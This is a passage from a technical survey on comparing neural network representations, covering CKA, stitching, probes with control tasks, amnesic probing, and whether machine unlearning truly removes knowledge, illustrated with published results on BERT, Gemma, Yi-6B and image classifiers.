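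With one large vision transformer and the receiver's outputs as the target, the test gave low agreement even when sender and receiver were the same network. The artificial images are also unlike photographs, so two networks could use the same features on real images and still respond differently to $x'$. A low score therefore doesn't prove that they use different cues in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check the test against, and they tested only image classifiers.

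### Claims that stitching supports against a low CKA

When two networks have a low CKA but stitch well, the stitching result supports only the claim that, on these inputs, the sender's layer separates the classes well enough for the joining layer and the receiver to label them correctly. This is good evidence against reading the low CKA as a sign that the sender has lost the information needed for the task. It doesn't show that the networks use the same features, that they would make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data, or that CKA is wrong about the geometry.

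The case for a shared representation is stronger if the cut leaves much of the receiver in place, an untrained sender fails on the same task, and the pair also passes the test with artificial images. Low CKA and good stitching are also compatible in theory. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to put an upper bound on the error after stitching. Such a bound can guarantee good stitching when alignment is high, but stitching may still work when alignment is low.

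Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested the kind of pair used in the 2021 SimCLR comparison, a SimCLR sender and a receiver trained with labels on CIFAR-10. In their test, agreement fell more sharply for this pair than for two networks with different seeds. CKA had ranked the pairs in the same order, while ordinary stitching had found almost no difference. So at least part of the dissimilarity CKA measured was probably real, although it did not prevent the stitched network from classifying the images.

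## A property that a probe can read but the model does not use

Stitching at the last cut amounts to training a linear probe, and probes have much the same weakness as joining layers. A probe may find a property, such as whether a word is a noun, even when the model's behaviour does not depend on it.

A probe's success can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned the task itself, needing little from the representation beyond the identity of each input. Training it on random labels can reveal this. Or the representation may contain the information without it affecting the model's output, which only an intervention can test.

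### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "the" might always count as a verb and "dog" as a number. Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

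$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, of which 950 also occurred in the training text. A probe that has memorised one label per word gets about 950 right with random labels, or 95%. With real labels, the same kind of probe gives each word its most common part of speech. If that is correct for 920 words, its accuracy is 92%, and its selectivity (accuracy with real labels minus accuracy with random labels) is −3 points. The probe used only the identity of the words, so the 92% is not good evidence that the representation encodes grammar.

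Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer were less extreme:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real labels and by 21.6 points on random ones. When the task was to find the word each word depends on grammatically, a large probe scored higher with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

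Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on it.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real labels. Critics have also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike natural language because it requires a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective by this measure but the most selective by another, and questions whether accuracy on random labels depends on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing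 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a probe that memorises a lot scores worse.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe seems likely to take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, with an AUROC that was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

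### Properties that the training task did not need

A probe that passes a control task may still be reading a property the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

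Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% for the past-tense network and 63.8% for the other. Both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing and still almost equal.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Although the "c" was irrelevant to the task, a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations retained less information about it, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep irrelevant information.

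### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses what a probe can read. Their method removes a property and measures the effect on BERT's ability to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this replaces each activation vector $x$ with $x-(w^\top x)\,w$.
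3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the result to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These results are for BERT's last layer, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal because the words were visible to BERT in this version of the test.

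| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
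| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries much more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information from BERT did not hurt its word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information did hurt prediction, especially for words such as "and" and "of". BERT then often predicted nouns or verbs in their place.

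The data from Elazar and colleagues don't establish their further claim that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance. Removing 738 of 768 directions would ruin almost any layer, whatever the directions encoded. If we subtract the damage caused by the random control, the loss for grammatical dependency shrinks from 87 points to 5, and the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance becomes about 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish whether the two are correlated. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend on this correlation, and it is enough to show that a probe can read a property that the model doesn't use at the layer tested.

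### A truth probe in Gemma

More recent work has tried to identify which parts of a probe's signal a language model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B when the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

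They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

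The contrast was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Deleting the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only ones. They also chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's output, taking its activation into account. Deleting those changed 17.6% of the answers, more than deleting the 16 shared features did. So the probe was reading information that affects the output, but it would be a mistake to identify that information from the probe's weights alone.

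Intervening along a direction found by a probe can control behaviour in one model but not in another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that process both images and text. Probes were informative in both, but intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no reliable effect in BAGEL. Intervening on 16 directions in BAGEL did not help either.

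### Knowledge that does not appear in answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge language models hold but do not express. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and defined knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. They computed external scores from the model's output probabilities and an internal score from a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers.

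They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. In all three, the probe measured more knowledge than any external score did. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

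This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than Usama and Chang's study of sixteen models, where the correctness probe barely beat guessing. However, the researchers had to supply the missing answers, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores were not, which may explain some of the gap.

In other cases the disagreement comes from a flaw in the behavioural test. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" to every question, so their accuracy is exactly 50%, even though a probe can recover the correct verdict. Tracing the verdict from the hidden states to the answer showed that the models lost it only at the last step. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for true statements and 0.7 for false ones. It always answers "yes",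 but anyone who can see the probabilities can separate the two kinds of statement without a probe by using a cutoff of 0.8.

Studies can also exaggerate the gap by comparing different quantities. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference, 53 percentage points, as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC summarises performance across every possible cutoff, whereas the share of hazards caught depends on a single cutoff and would be 100% for a model that called every case hazardous. It would be fairer to set the probe's cutoff so that the probe raised as many false alarms as the model, then compare how many hazards each caught.

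A probe that detects a model's errors may not help much in correcting them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that prompting a model again when a probe flagged an error corrected some wrong answers but made correct ones wrong at a similar rate. Models trained to forget data pose the opposite problem, because a probe may still find information that their answers no longer reveal.

### Where fine-tuning changes a model and which parts matter

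A change in a representation, like a property that a probe can read, need not affect the output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the ones that matter most to the task. They fine-tuned four fairly small models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

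They measured change in three ways. First, they fed each layer's activations straight into the model's output head and scored the resulting answers before and after fine-tuning. Because this method depends on the output head, they also calculated CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions of each layer. Finally, they measured how much each layer's attention to the input tokens had shifted.

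To measure causal importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component $u$ into another component $v$. For each input $x$ they made a corrupted copy $x'$, for example by masking "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". The importance of an edge is then

$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\langle\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\right\rangle\right|,$$

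where $a_v(x)-a_v(x')$ is the change in $v$'s activations when the signal from $u$ is corrupted, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one. The gradient $\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}$ estimates how much that change would affect the margin, which avoids running the model separately for every edge.

Since this is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked it by patching in the corrupted signals. Patching the 400 highest-scoring edges reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges.

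CKA fell mainly in the last tenth of the layers, to around 0.7–0.9, and the scores from the output head also improved mostly in later layers. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance. They support this with plots that compare importance with changes in attention rather than with CKA, and they don't give a correlation coefficient.

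We should expect some separation between the two. A layer that did essential work before fine-tuning can stay as it was and still be essential afterwards. CKA in a late layer also reflects changes in all the layers before it, so it can fall there even if the late layer's own weights have hardly changed. A more direct test would be to restore one layer's original activations in the fine-tuned model and check whether the improvement disappears.

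Li and colleagues also infer from the low scores of early layers that these layers hold little information about the task. But training fits the output head to the last layer, so it may be unable to read the earlier ones. A probe that learns nothing can miss information that the model uses, which is the opposite of the fault Hewitt and Liang studied.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can damage more than its target. Elazar and colleagues removed information about grammatical dependency from BERT, then gave it the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered to only 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information as well. Random removals show how much harm the procedure itself can cause, but they can also be too weak a control. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so deleting one at random usually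 has no effect.

Tiwari and colleagues also checked whether the answers changed only because the later layers received abnormal activations. Deleting the shared features removed only 5.7% of the activations' length on average, and Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time. These checks rule out a general breakdown, but abnormal activations could still have changed which of the two answers Gemma gave.

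When an intervention has no effect, the property may be stored in a form that the intervention cannot remove. Suppose a property depends on whether two neurons have the same sign. Neither neuron is informative by itself, so a linear probe finds nothing to remove, but a later layer can still combine them. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such leftover information in BERT. When they removed coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so those layers had recovered much of the removed information.

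The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers reduced its ability to predict hidden words, but removing it from the last layer made no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues consider unchanged performance more informative than a drop, because it shows that the model can manage without the property. That is true only if the removal worked, and sometimes an intervention has no effect. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers used a probe to steer a model's activations towards a different answer. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its answer, because it should certainly have worked there. It changed none of 400 answers, so they treated the method's results as uninterpretable.

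They then swapped in activations associated with another candidate answer. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. Even so, they did not conclude that the final answer was independent of those activations, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

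## Unlearning and fine-tuning: the behavioural score misses what happened inside

Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's last layer and sometimes found no change in its predictions. Further training can do the reverse, removing a behaviour while leaving intact the information it relied on. This is a serious problem for machine unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, for example when someone invokes the EU's right to be forgotten. The usual evidence of success is behavioural. The model should do badly on the chosen data (the forget set) and still do well on everything else (the retain set).

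A stricter ideal is for the unlearned model to be like the retrained reference $A(D\setminus D_f)$, a model trained from scratch with the same procedure $A$ on the full training set $D$ minus the forget set $D_f$. Training this reference takes about as much compute as training the original, so developers look for shortcuts and then need a way to check whether the shortcuts worked.

### Language models that recover what they had lost

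In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested several shortcuts on fairly small open language models, mainly Yi-6B, which has six billion parameters. The forget set consisted of research abstracts and computer code. The simplest method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen text less probable. They applied it for 100 deletion requests in a row, then briefly fine-tuned the model on the forget set, a step they call relearning, to see whether the lost ability came back.

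Yi-6B originally had an accuracy of 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set (presumably the share of next tokens it predicted correctly). The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Retain set: unlearned → relearned | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | near 1 |
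| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | near 1 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | low |

In the second row, the score on the forget set suggests the material is almost gone, while CKA suggests the model has hardly changed. Relearning supports the CKA result, because brief training restored the old accuracy. Other models gave similar results. At a learning rate of 0.000006, accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell from 76.4% to 0.4% and returned to 76.5% after relearning. Four unlearning methods that were more elaborate, tested on Yi-6B at a learning rate of 0.000005, reduced accuracy to 15–27%, and relearning brought it back to 72–79%.

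The behavioural score cannot separate the recoverable cases from the rest. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was 0.0% at a learning rate of 0.000006 and also at 0.00003, but it recovered to 79.2% in the first case and 2.1% in the second. An internal measure did separate them before any relearning. Xu and colleagues calculated how far the average activation had moved in the plane of the original's first two principal components, and averaged this over the layers. The distance was 32 in the recoverable case and 133 in the other. (CKA ignores such shifts, so the two measures complement each other.)

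The distance is less useful for comparing methods or models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and relearning restored accuracy to 77.2%. Negative preference optimisation, at a higher learning rate, moved them by only 1.26, yet accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. A threshold chosen for one method could therefore give the wrong answer for another.

The second row of the table is also a poor example of targeted forgetting, because accuracy on the retain set collapsed too, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model lost the ability to predict text in general. Xu and colleagues explain this with a perturbation argument. Small changes to the weights, especially in the last layers, can shift the output probabilities a great deal while leaving the earlier representations much the same. Large changes spread over many layers compound, and the representations deteriorate.

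On this account, a CKA near 1 means that most of the model's internal mechanisms remain. But CKA could stay high even if small components were lost, as in the BERT deletion experiment. Here, those components might include any traces of particular abstracts.

### What relearning speed can settle

Relearning can help settle the conflict because it tests whether the surviving representation is useful for the material in question. If the information is still there, a little training should reconnect it to the output; otherwise, the model has to learn the material again.

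The choice of training data matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues took the version of Yi-6B with 0.0% accuracy on the forget set and fine-tuned it on three kinds of text. The amounts are relative to the size of the forget set, and the table gives accuracy on the forget set afterwards:

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
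| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The first column is weaker evidence of retention than it looks, because the training text contains the answers. With some of the other unlearning methods, relearning took Yi-6B to 83.8%, about five points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have reorganised the representations helpfully. A simpler explanation is that the model had one more round of training on the forget set than the original.

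The other two columns avoid this weakness, since a model can't learn the forgotten abstracts from unrelated text. But a competent language model can predict many of the words in an abstract it has never seen, so the recovery to 65.7% may be mostly a recovery of general ability. To know how much of it depends on memory of the forget set, we would need the accuracy of a model that never saw that set. Xu and colleagues instead compare their models with the original, and note that retraining a large language model is prohibitively expensive.

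With a retrained reference, the test becomes much clearer. Give both models the same relearning data, and let $n_u(a)$ and $n_r(a)$ be the number of examples that the unlearned model and the reference need to reach accuracy $a$. The saving is

$$1-\frac{n_u(a)}{n_r(a)}.$$

If the reference needs 1,000 examples to reach 75% and the unlearned model needs 100, the saving is 90%, so the unlearned model must have kept something that helps it learn this material. A saving near zero means that it learns the material no faster than the reference.

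Two precautions make the comparison fairer. The first is to repair the model's general ability with unrelated text before relearning, because a model that has lost this ability starts at a disadvantage, which could hide a real reduction in the training it needs to relearn. The second is to relearn one part of the forget set and test on another part that shares no facts with it. Otherwise the test partly measures how quickly the model memorises new text.

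Weaker attempts to recover supposedly deleted knowledge can give false reassurance. On the same version of Yi-6B, Xu and colleagues tried rounding the weights to four bits, paraphrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak (a prefix meant to get around a model's restrictions) and including five examples from the forget set in the prompt. Earlier studies had used some of these methods to recover such knowledge from other models. Here accuracy never rose above 0.03%, but fine-tuning the same weights restored it to 78%.

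A slow recovery is hard to interpret too. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to cause lasting, fairly targeted forgetting. It updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on that set fell to 27.8% and reached only 31.5% after relearning, while accuracy on the retain set fell to 51.4%. But the relearning data was unrelated text, which had produced the slowest recovery in the earlier test, so they were right to call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

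### Image classifiers that change mainly in the last layer

It is easy to see how accuracy can vanish without any change in the representation if we consider an image classifier. Its last layer turns the activations $z$ into a score for each class $k$,

$$s_k=w_k\cdot z+b_k,$$

and the highest score determines the answer. Lowering $b_k$ far enough for one class ensures that the classifier never gives that answer. Accuracy on the class drops to zero, but $z$ is exactly the same as before, so CKA with the original is 1 and a probe reads the class as well as ever.

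Real unlearning methods are less crude, but some produce a similar result. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made image classifiers forget 100 random classes of ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. Several methods came close to the retrained reference in accuracy, but every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the reference when measured by CKA. They conclude that current methods either ruin the representation or mostly modify the classifier on top of it.

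Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) call this superficial forgetting in *Erase at the Core*. They cite earlier studies that froze an unlearned network, trained only a new last layer, and recovered much of the accuracy on the forgotten classes. In their own ImageNet tests, the DELETE method reduced accuracy on 100 forgotten classes from 79.0% to 1.6%, but CKA between the unlearned and original networks was still 0.97.

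*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different parts of the data about the same cases. Each runs its own network and sends the activations to whoever holds the labels. Any information left in them is a practical risk, because other parties can see the activations without going through the classifier.

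One of the methods tested, boundary unlearning, moves the classifier's boundaries so that images of the forgotten class fall into other classes. On chest X-rays it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but a linear probe could still tell that class from the others 94.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. When the method ran for longer, 20 passes through the data, the probe was still right 95.4% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the remaining classes had fallen from about 93% to 68%.

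### A model that never saw the data can resemble the original

A high CKA or a successful probe does not prove that unlearning has failed, because the retrained reference, which cannot have retained anything, often gives the same readings.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the reference's CKA with the original was between 0.978 and 0.992 on the five image datasets for which they report it. A probe also separated the forgotten class in the reference's activations with 72% to 83% accuracy. A network that has learned to tell trucks, ships and horses apart has features for shape and texture, and images of an unfamiliar class will usually produce a distinctive combination of them. The probe then attaches the missing label to that combination. A control task with random labels would not reveal that the label came from the probe, because the class really is separable.

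Lee and colleagues report a larger gap between the reference and unlearned models in their hardest test, which used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to a separate collection of bird photographs and measured CKA with the original network on new images from those classes. They also used each network's activations to identify the species in the bird photographs with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the label of the most similar labelled images.

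| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | CKA with the original | Accuracy on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 1 | 43.0% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 0.787 | 22.8% |
| PL (pseudo-labelling) | 0.37% | 0.940 | 37.2% |
| DUCK | 0.10% | 0.864 | 29.1% |
| Erase at the Core | 0% | 0.779 | 45.5% |

PL's CKA of 0.940 is suspicious because it is well above the reference's 0.787, not because it is close to 1. On another architecture, Swin-Tiny, with 100 random classes to forget, PL had a CKA of 0.892 and the reference 0.893. Treating any score above 0.85 as proof of retention would have led to the wrong conclusion about the reference too.

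Matching the reference's CKA is not enough either. Erase at the Core, Lee and colleagues' method, trains several layers at once to mix the forgotten classes in with the others. The resulting model's CKA with the original was 0.779, almost the same as the reference's 0.787. Yet bird species could be identified more accurately from its activations than from the original's, and twice as accurately as from the reference's. By CKA, the two models had changed about equally from the original, but they had changed in different ways.

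A low CKA can accompany poor forgetting too. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a network unlearned with SalUn had a CKA of 0.593 with the original, well below the reference's 0.726, but it still recognised 44.9% of the training images it should have forgotten. On chest X-rays, boundary unlearning gave a CKA of 0.957, compared with 0.981 for the reference. By CKA alone, it changed the network more than retraining did, but the probe was 15 points more accurate on its activations than on the reference's.

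Treating a lower CKA as better can therefore reward the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues combine nine measures into an overall score, one of which is 100 minus CKA (on a scale of 0 to 100). On the ImageNet test with 100 random classes, Erase at the Core scores highest, at 85.8. The retrained reference, which they call the gold standard, would score only about 57.3 by the same formula, behind four of the ten unlearning methods, including one that lost half its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep.

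### Comparing with the retrained reference

The right question is whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained reference, whatever its similarity to the original. Yu and colleagues state this as a condition for every measure $m$,

$$|m(\text{unlearned})-m(\text{reference})|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. For probes, they call the difference in accuracy the forgetting gap. On chest X-rays, the gap for boundary unlearning is 94.7% minus 79.2%, or about 15 points. On CIFAR-10 it is only 4 points, even though the probe's accuracy of 86.8% looks high in isolation.

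A negative gap can mean that unlearning damaged the representation as a whole. This happened with a method called UNSIR, which made the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 13 points harder to read than it was in the reference. The model's accuracy on the remaining classes was 23.3%, compared with 89.7% for the reference.

The Information Difference Index, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work, estimates how much information the activations contain about the forgotten labels. It then rescales the result so that the original model scores 1 and the reference scores 0. PL on Swin-Tiny scored 0.52, so by this estimate about half of the difference in information between the original and the reference remained. Yet PL and the reference had the same CKA with the original.

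The most direct comparison using CKA is between the unlearned model and the reference. Kim and colleagues made this comparison and found that every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the reference. But an unlearned model and a reference would differ somewhat even if unlearning had worked perfectly, because the unlearned model starts from the original's weights, whereas a reference trained from scratch usually starts from new random ones.

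Training several references with different seeds would show how much difference to expect from the seed alone. If two references have a CKA of 0.85 with each other, an unlearned model can hardly score above about 0.85 with either. It would also help to train a second copy of the original model with a new seed. If this copy is as close to the references as the unlearned model is, CKA cannot detect any benefit from unlearning.

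The reference model also has to be free of the forgotten data. Lee and colleagues started both their original and their retrained Swin-Tiny from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the ImageNet classes. The retrained model had therefore probably already been trained on the forgotten classes, which may be one reason it resembled the original so closely. Their ResNet-50 models don't have this problem because they were trained from scratch.

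When Yu and colleagues deleted a random 5% or 10% of the examples instead of a whole class, probes could not tell deleted examples from the others in any model, even those produced by methods that barely change the original model. A linear probe on these activations cannot detect whether the network trained on a particular example, so a forgetting gap of zero is not evidence of successful unlearning in this setting.

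The expense of training a reference model is an obstacle for large language models. Researchers can avoid much of it by studying facts that the model learned only during fine-tuning, because they then need to repeat only the fine-tuning to produce the reference. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, makes this possible. The results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, which may have appeared in thousands of documents.

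### Refusal rates that stay flat while the model changes

In the unlearning studies, behaviour changed much more than the representation did. Fine-tuning can produce the opposite pattern. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters on conversations chosen to make them helpful, harmless or both. They saved copies at regular intervals and compared the representations with a method from topology:

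1. Run 250 prompts through the model and treat each prompt's activations at one layer as a point.
2. Connect every pair of points closer than some distance $\varepsilon$, and gradually increase $\varepsilon$.
3. Record the values of $\varepsilon$ at which separate clusters merge and at which loops of connected points appear and fill in.
4. Compare these records, called barcodes, between one saved copy and the next.

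A large difference between barcodes means that the arrangement of the points has changed. In all four models, most of this change came early in training, often within the first 20 steps. Yet in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that the model refused stayed at about 2% to 3%, which Malhotra and colleagues regard as the noise floor. Refusals rose only in Phi-3, which had already had instruction training, to between 8% and 40%.

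The barcodes suggest that three of the models were reorganised internally, but refusal rates are too coarse to show that this had no effect on behaviour. Suppose a model starts its answer with either "Sure" or "Sorry" and always outputs the more probable word. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sorry" from 1% to 20%, the refusal rate is 0% before and after, although the model's output distribution has changed considerably.

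Malhotra and colleagues also used a finer behavioural measure that does detect such changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry" it is about 0.08. When they applied it to the models' next-token distributions, they found that behaviour had also changed during fine-tuning, at nearly the same time as the representations. In five of nine runs with three of the models, the barcodes changed fastest five steps before the outputs did. In the other four runs, both changed fastest at the same step. They saved copies of the models only every five steps, so this is weak evidence that the representation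 changes first.

The refusal rates were also imprecise because they came from only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2% to 3% is one or two refusals. If a model's true refusal rate had risen to 7%, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing two or fewer refusals. The flat line therefore rules out a large increase in refusals but not a modest one.

We also don't know whether the early reorganisation had much to do with safety. Models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless reorganised in almost the same way, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them at that stage. Both may simply have been adapting to the format of the conversations.

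Accuracy, like refusal, can hide a change in the model. Xu and colleagues report a version of Yi-6B whose accuracy on the forget set barely moved after unlearning, from 78.9% to 77.6%. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct tokens, rose from 3.8 to 38.5 on the same text and from 7.8 to 232 on the retain set. The model usually still ranked the correct token first, but when it didn't, it gave that token a much lower probability than before.

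A coarse score can even move in the wrong direction. When Xu and colleagues used negative preference optimisation to make Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 9.0% to 24.1%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, which has easier problems, fell from 80.1% to 71.8%. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics. The original model may often have given its MATH answers in a form that the automatic scoring did not accept. Reading those answers would show whether it did.

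## Networks with the same outputs and different insides: neither measure is at fault

Refusal rates and accuracy are coarse measures, so they can miss changes inside a model that a finer behavioural test would often detect. But two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have very different representations. No test of their outputs will then find a difference, and a similarity index that shows a difference in their representations is also correct. Braun and colleagues worked out how this happens in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough that every solution to a task has an exact description.

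### An invertible matrix between two layers

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden layer, then multiplies the hidden layer by a second matrix $W_2$, the readout, to get the output. An invertible matrix $Q$ after the first layer and its inverse before the second cancel out, as in the argument for the older indices based on canonical correlation:

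$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x=W_2W_1x .$$

The hidden layer, however, changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$.

Suppose the hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance. Let $Q$ multiply one unit by 100, so that the readout divides the same unit by 100. CKA between the original hidden layer and the new one is

$$\frac{100^2+99}{\sqrt{100}\cdot\sqrt{100^4+99}}\approx 0.10 .$$

The stretched unit dominates the new similarity table, much as a shifted subset of inputs does. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.60 on its scale of 0 to 2. PWCCA is exactly 1 because invertible linear maps don't change it.

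The network in this example need not be linear. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 multiplies its output by 100, so dividing its outgoing weights by 100 keeps the network's outputs unchanged.

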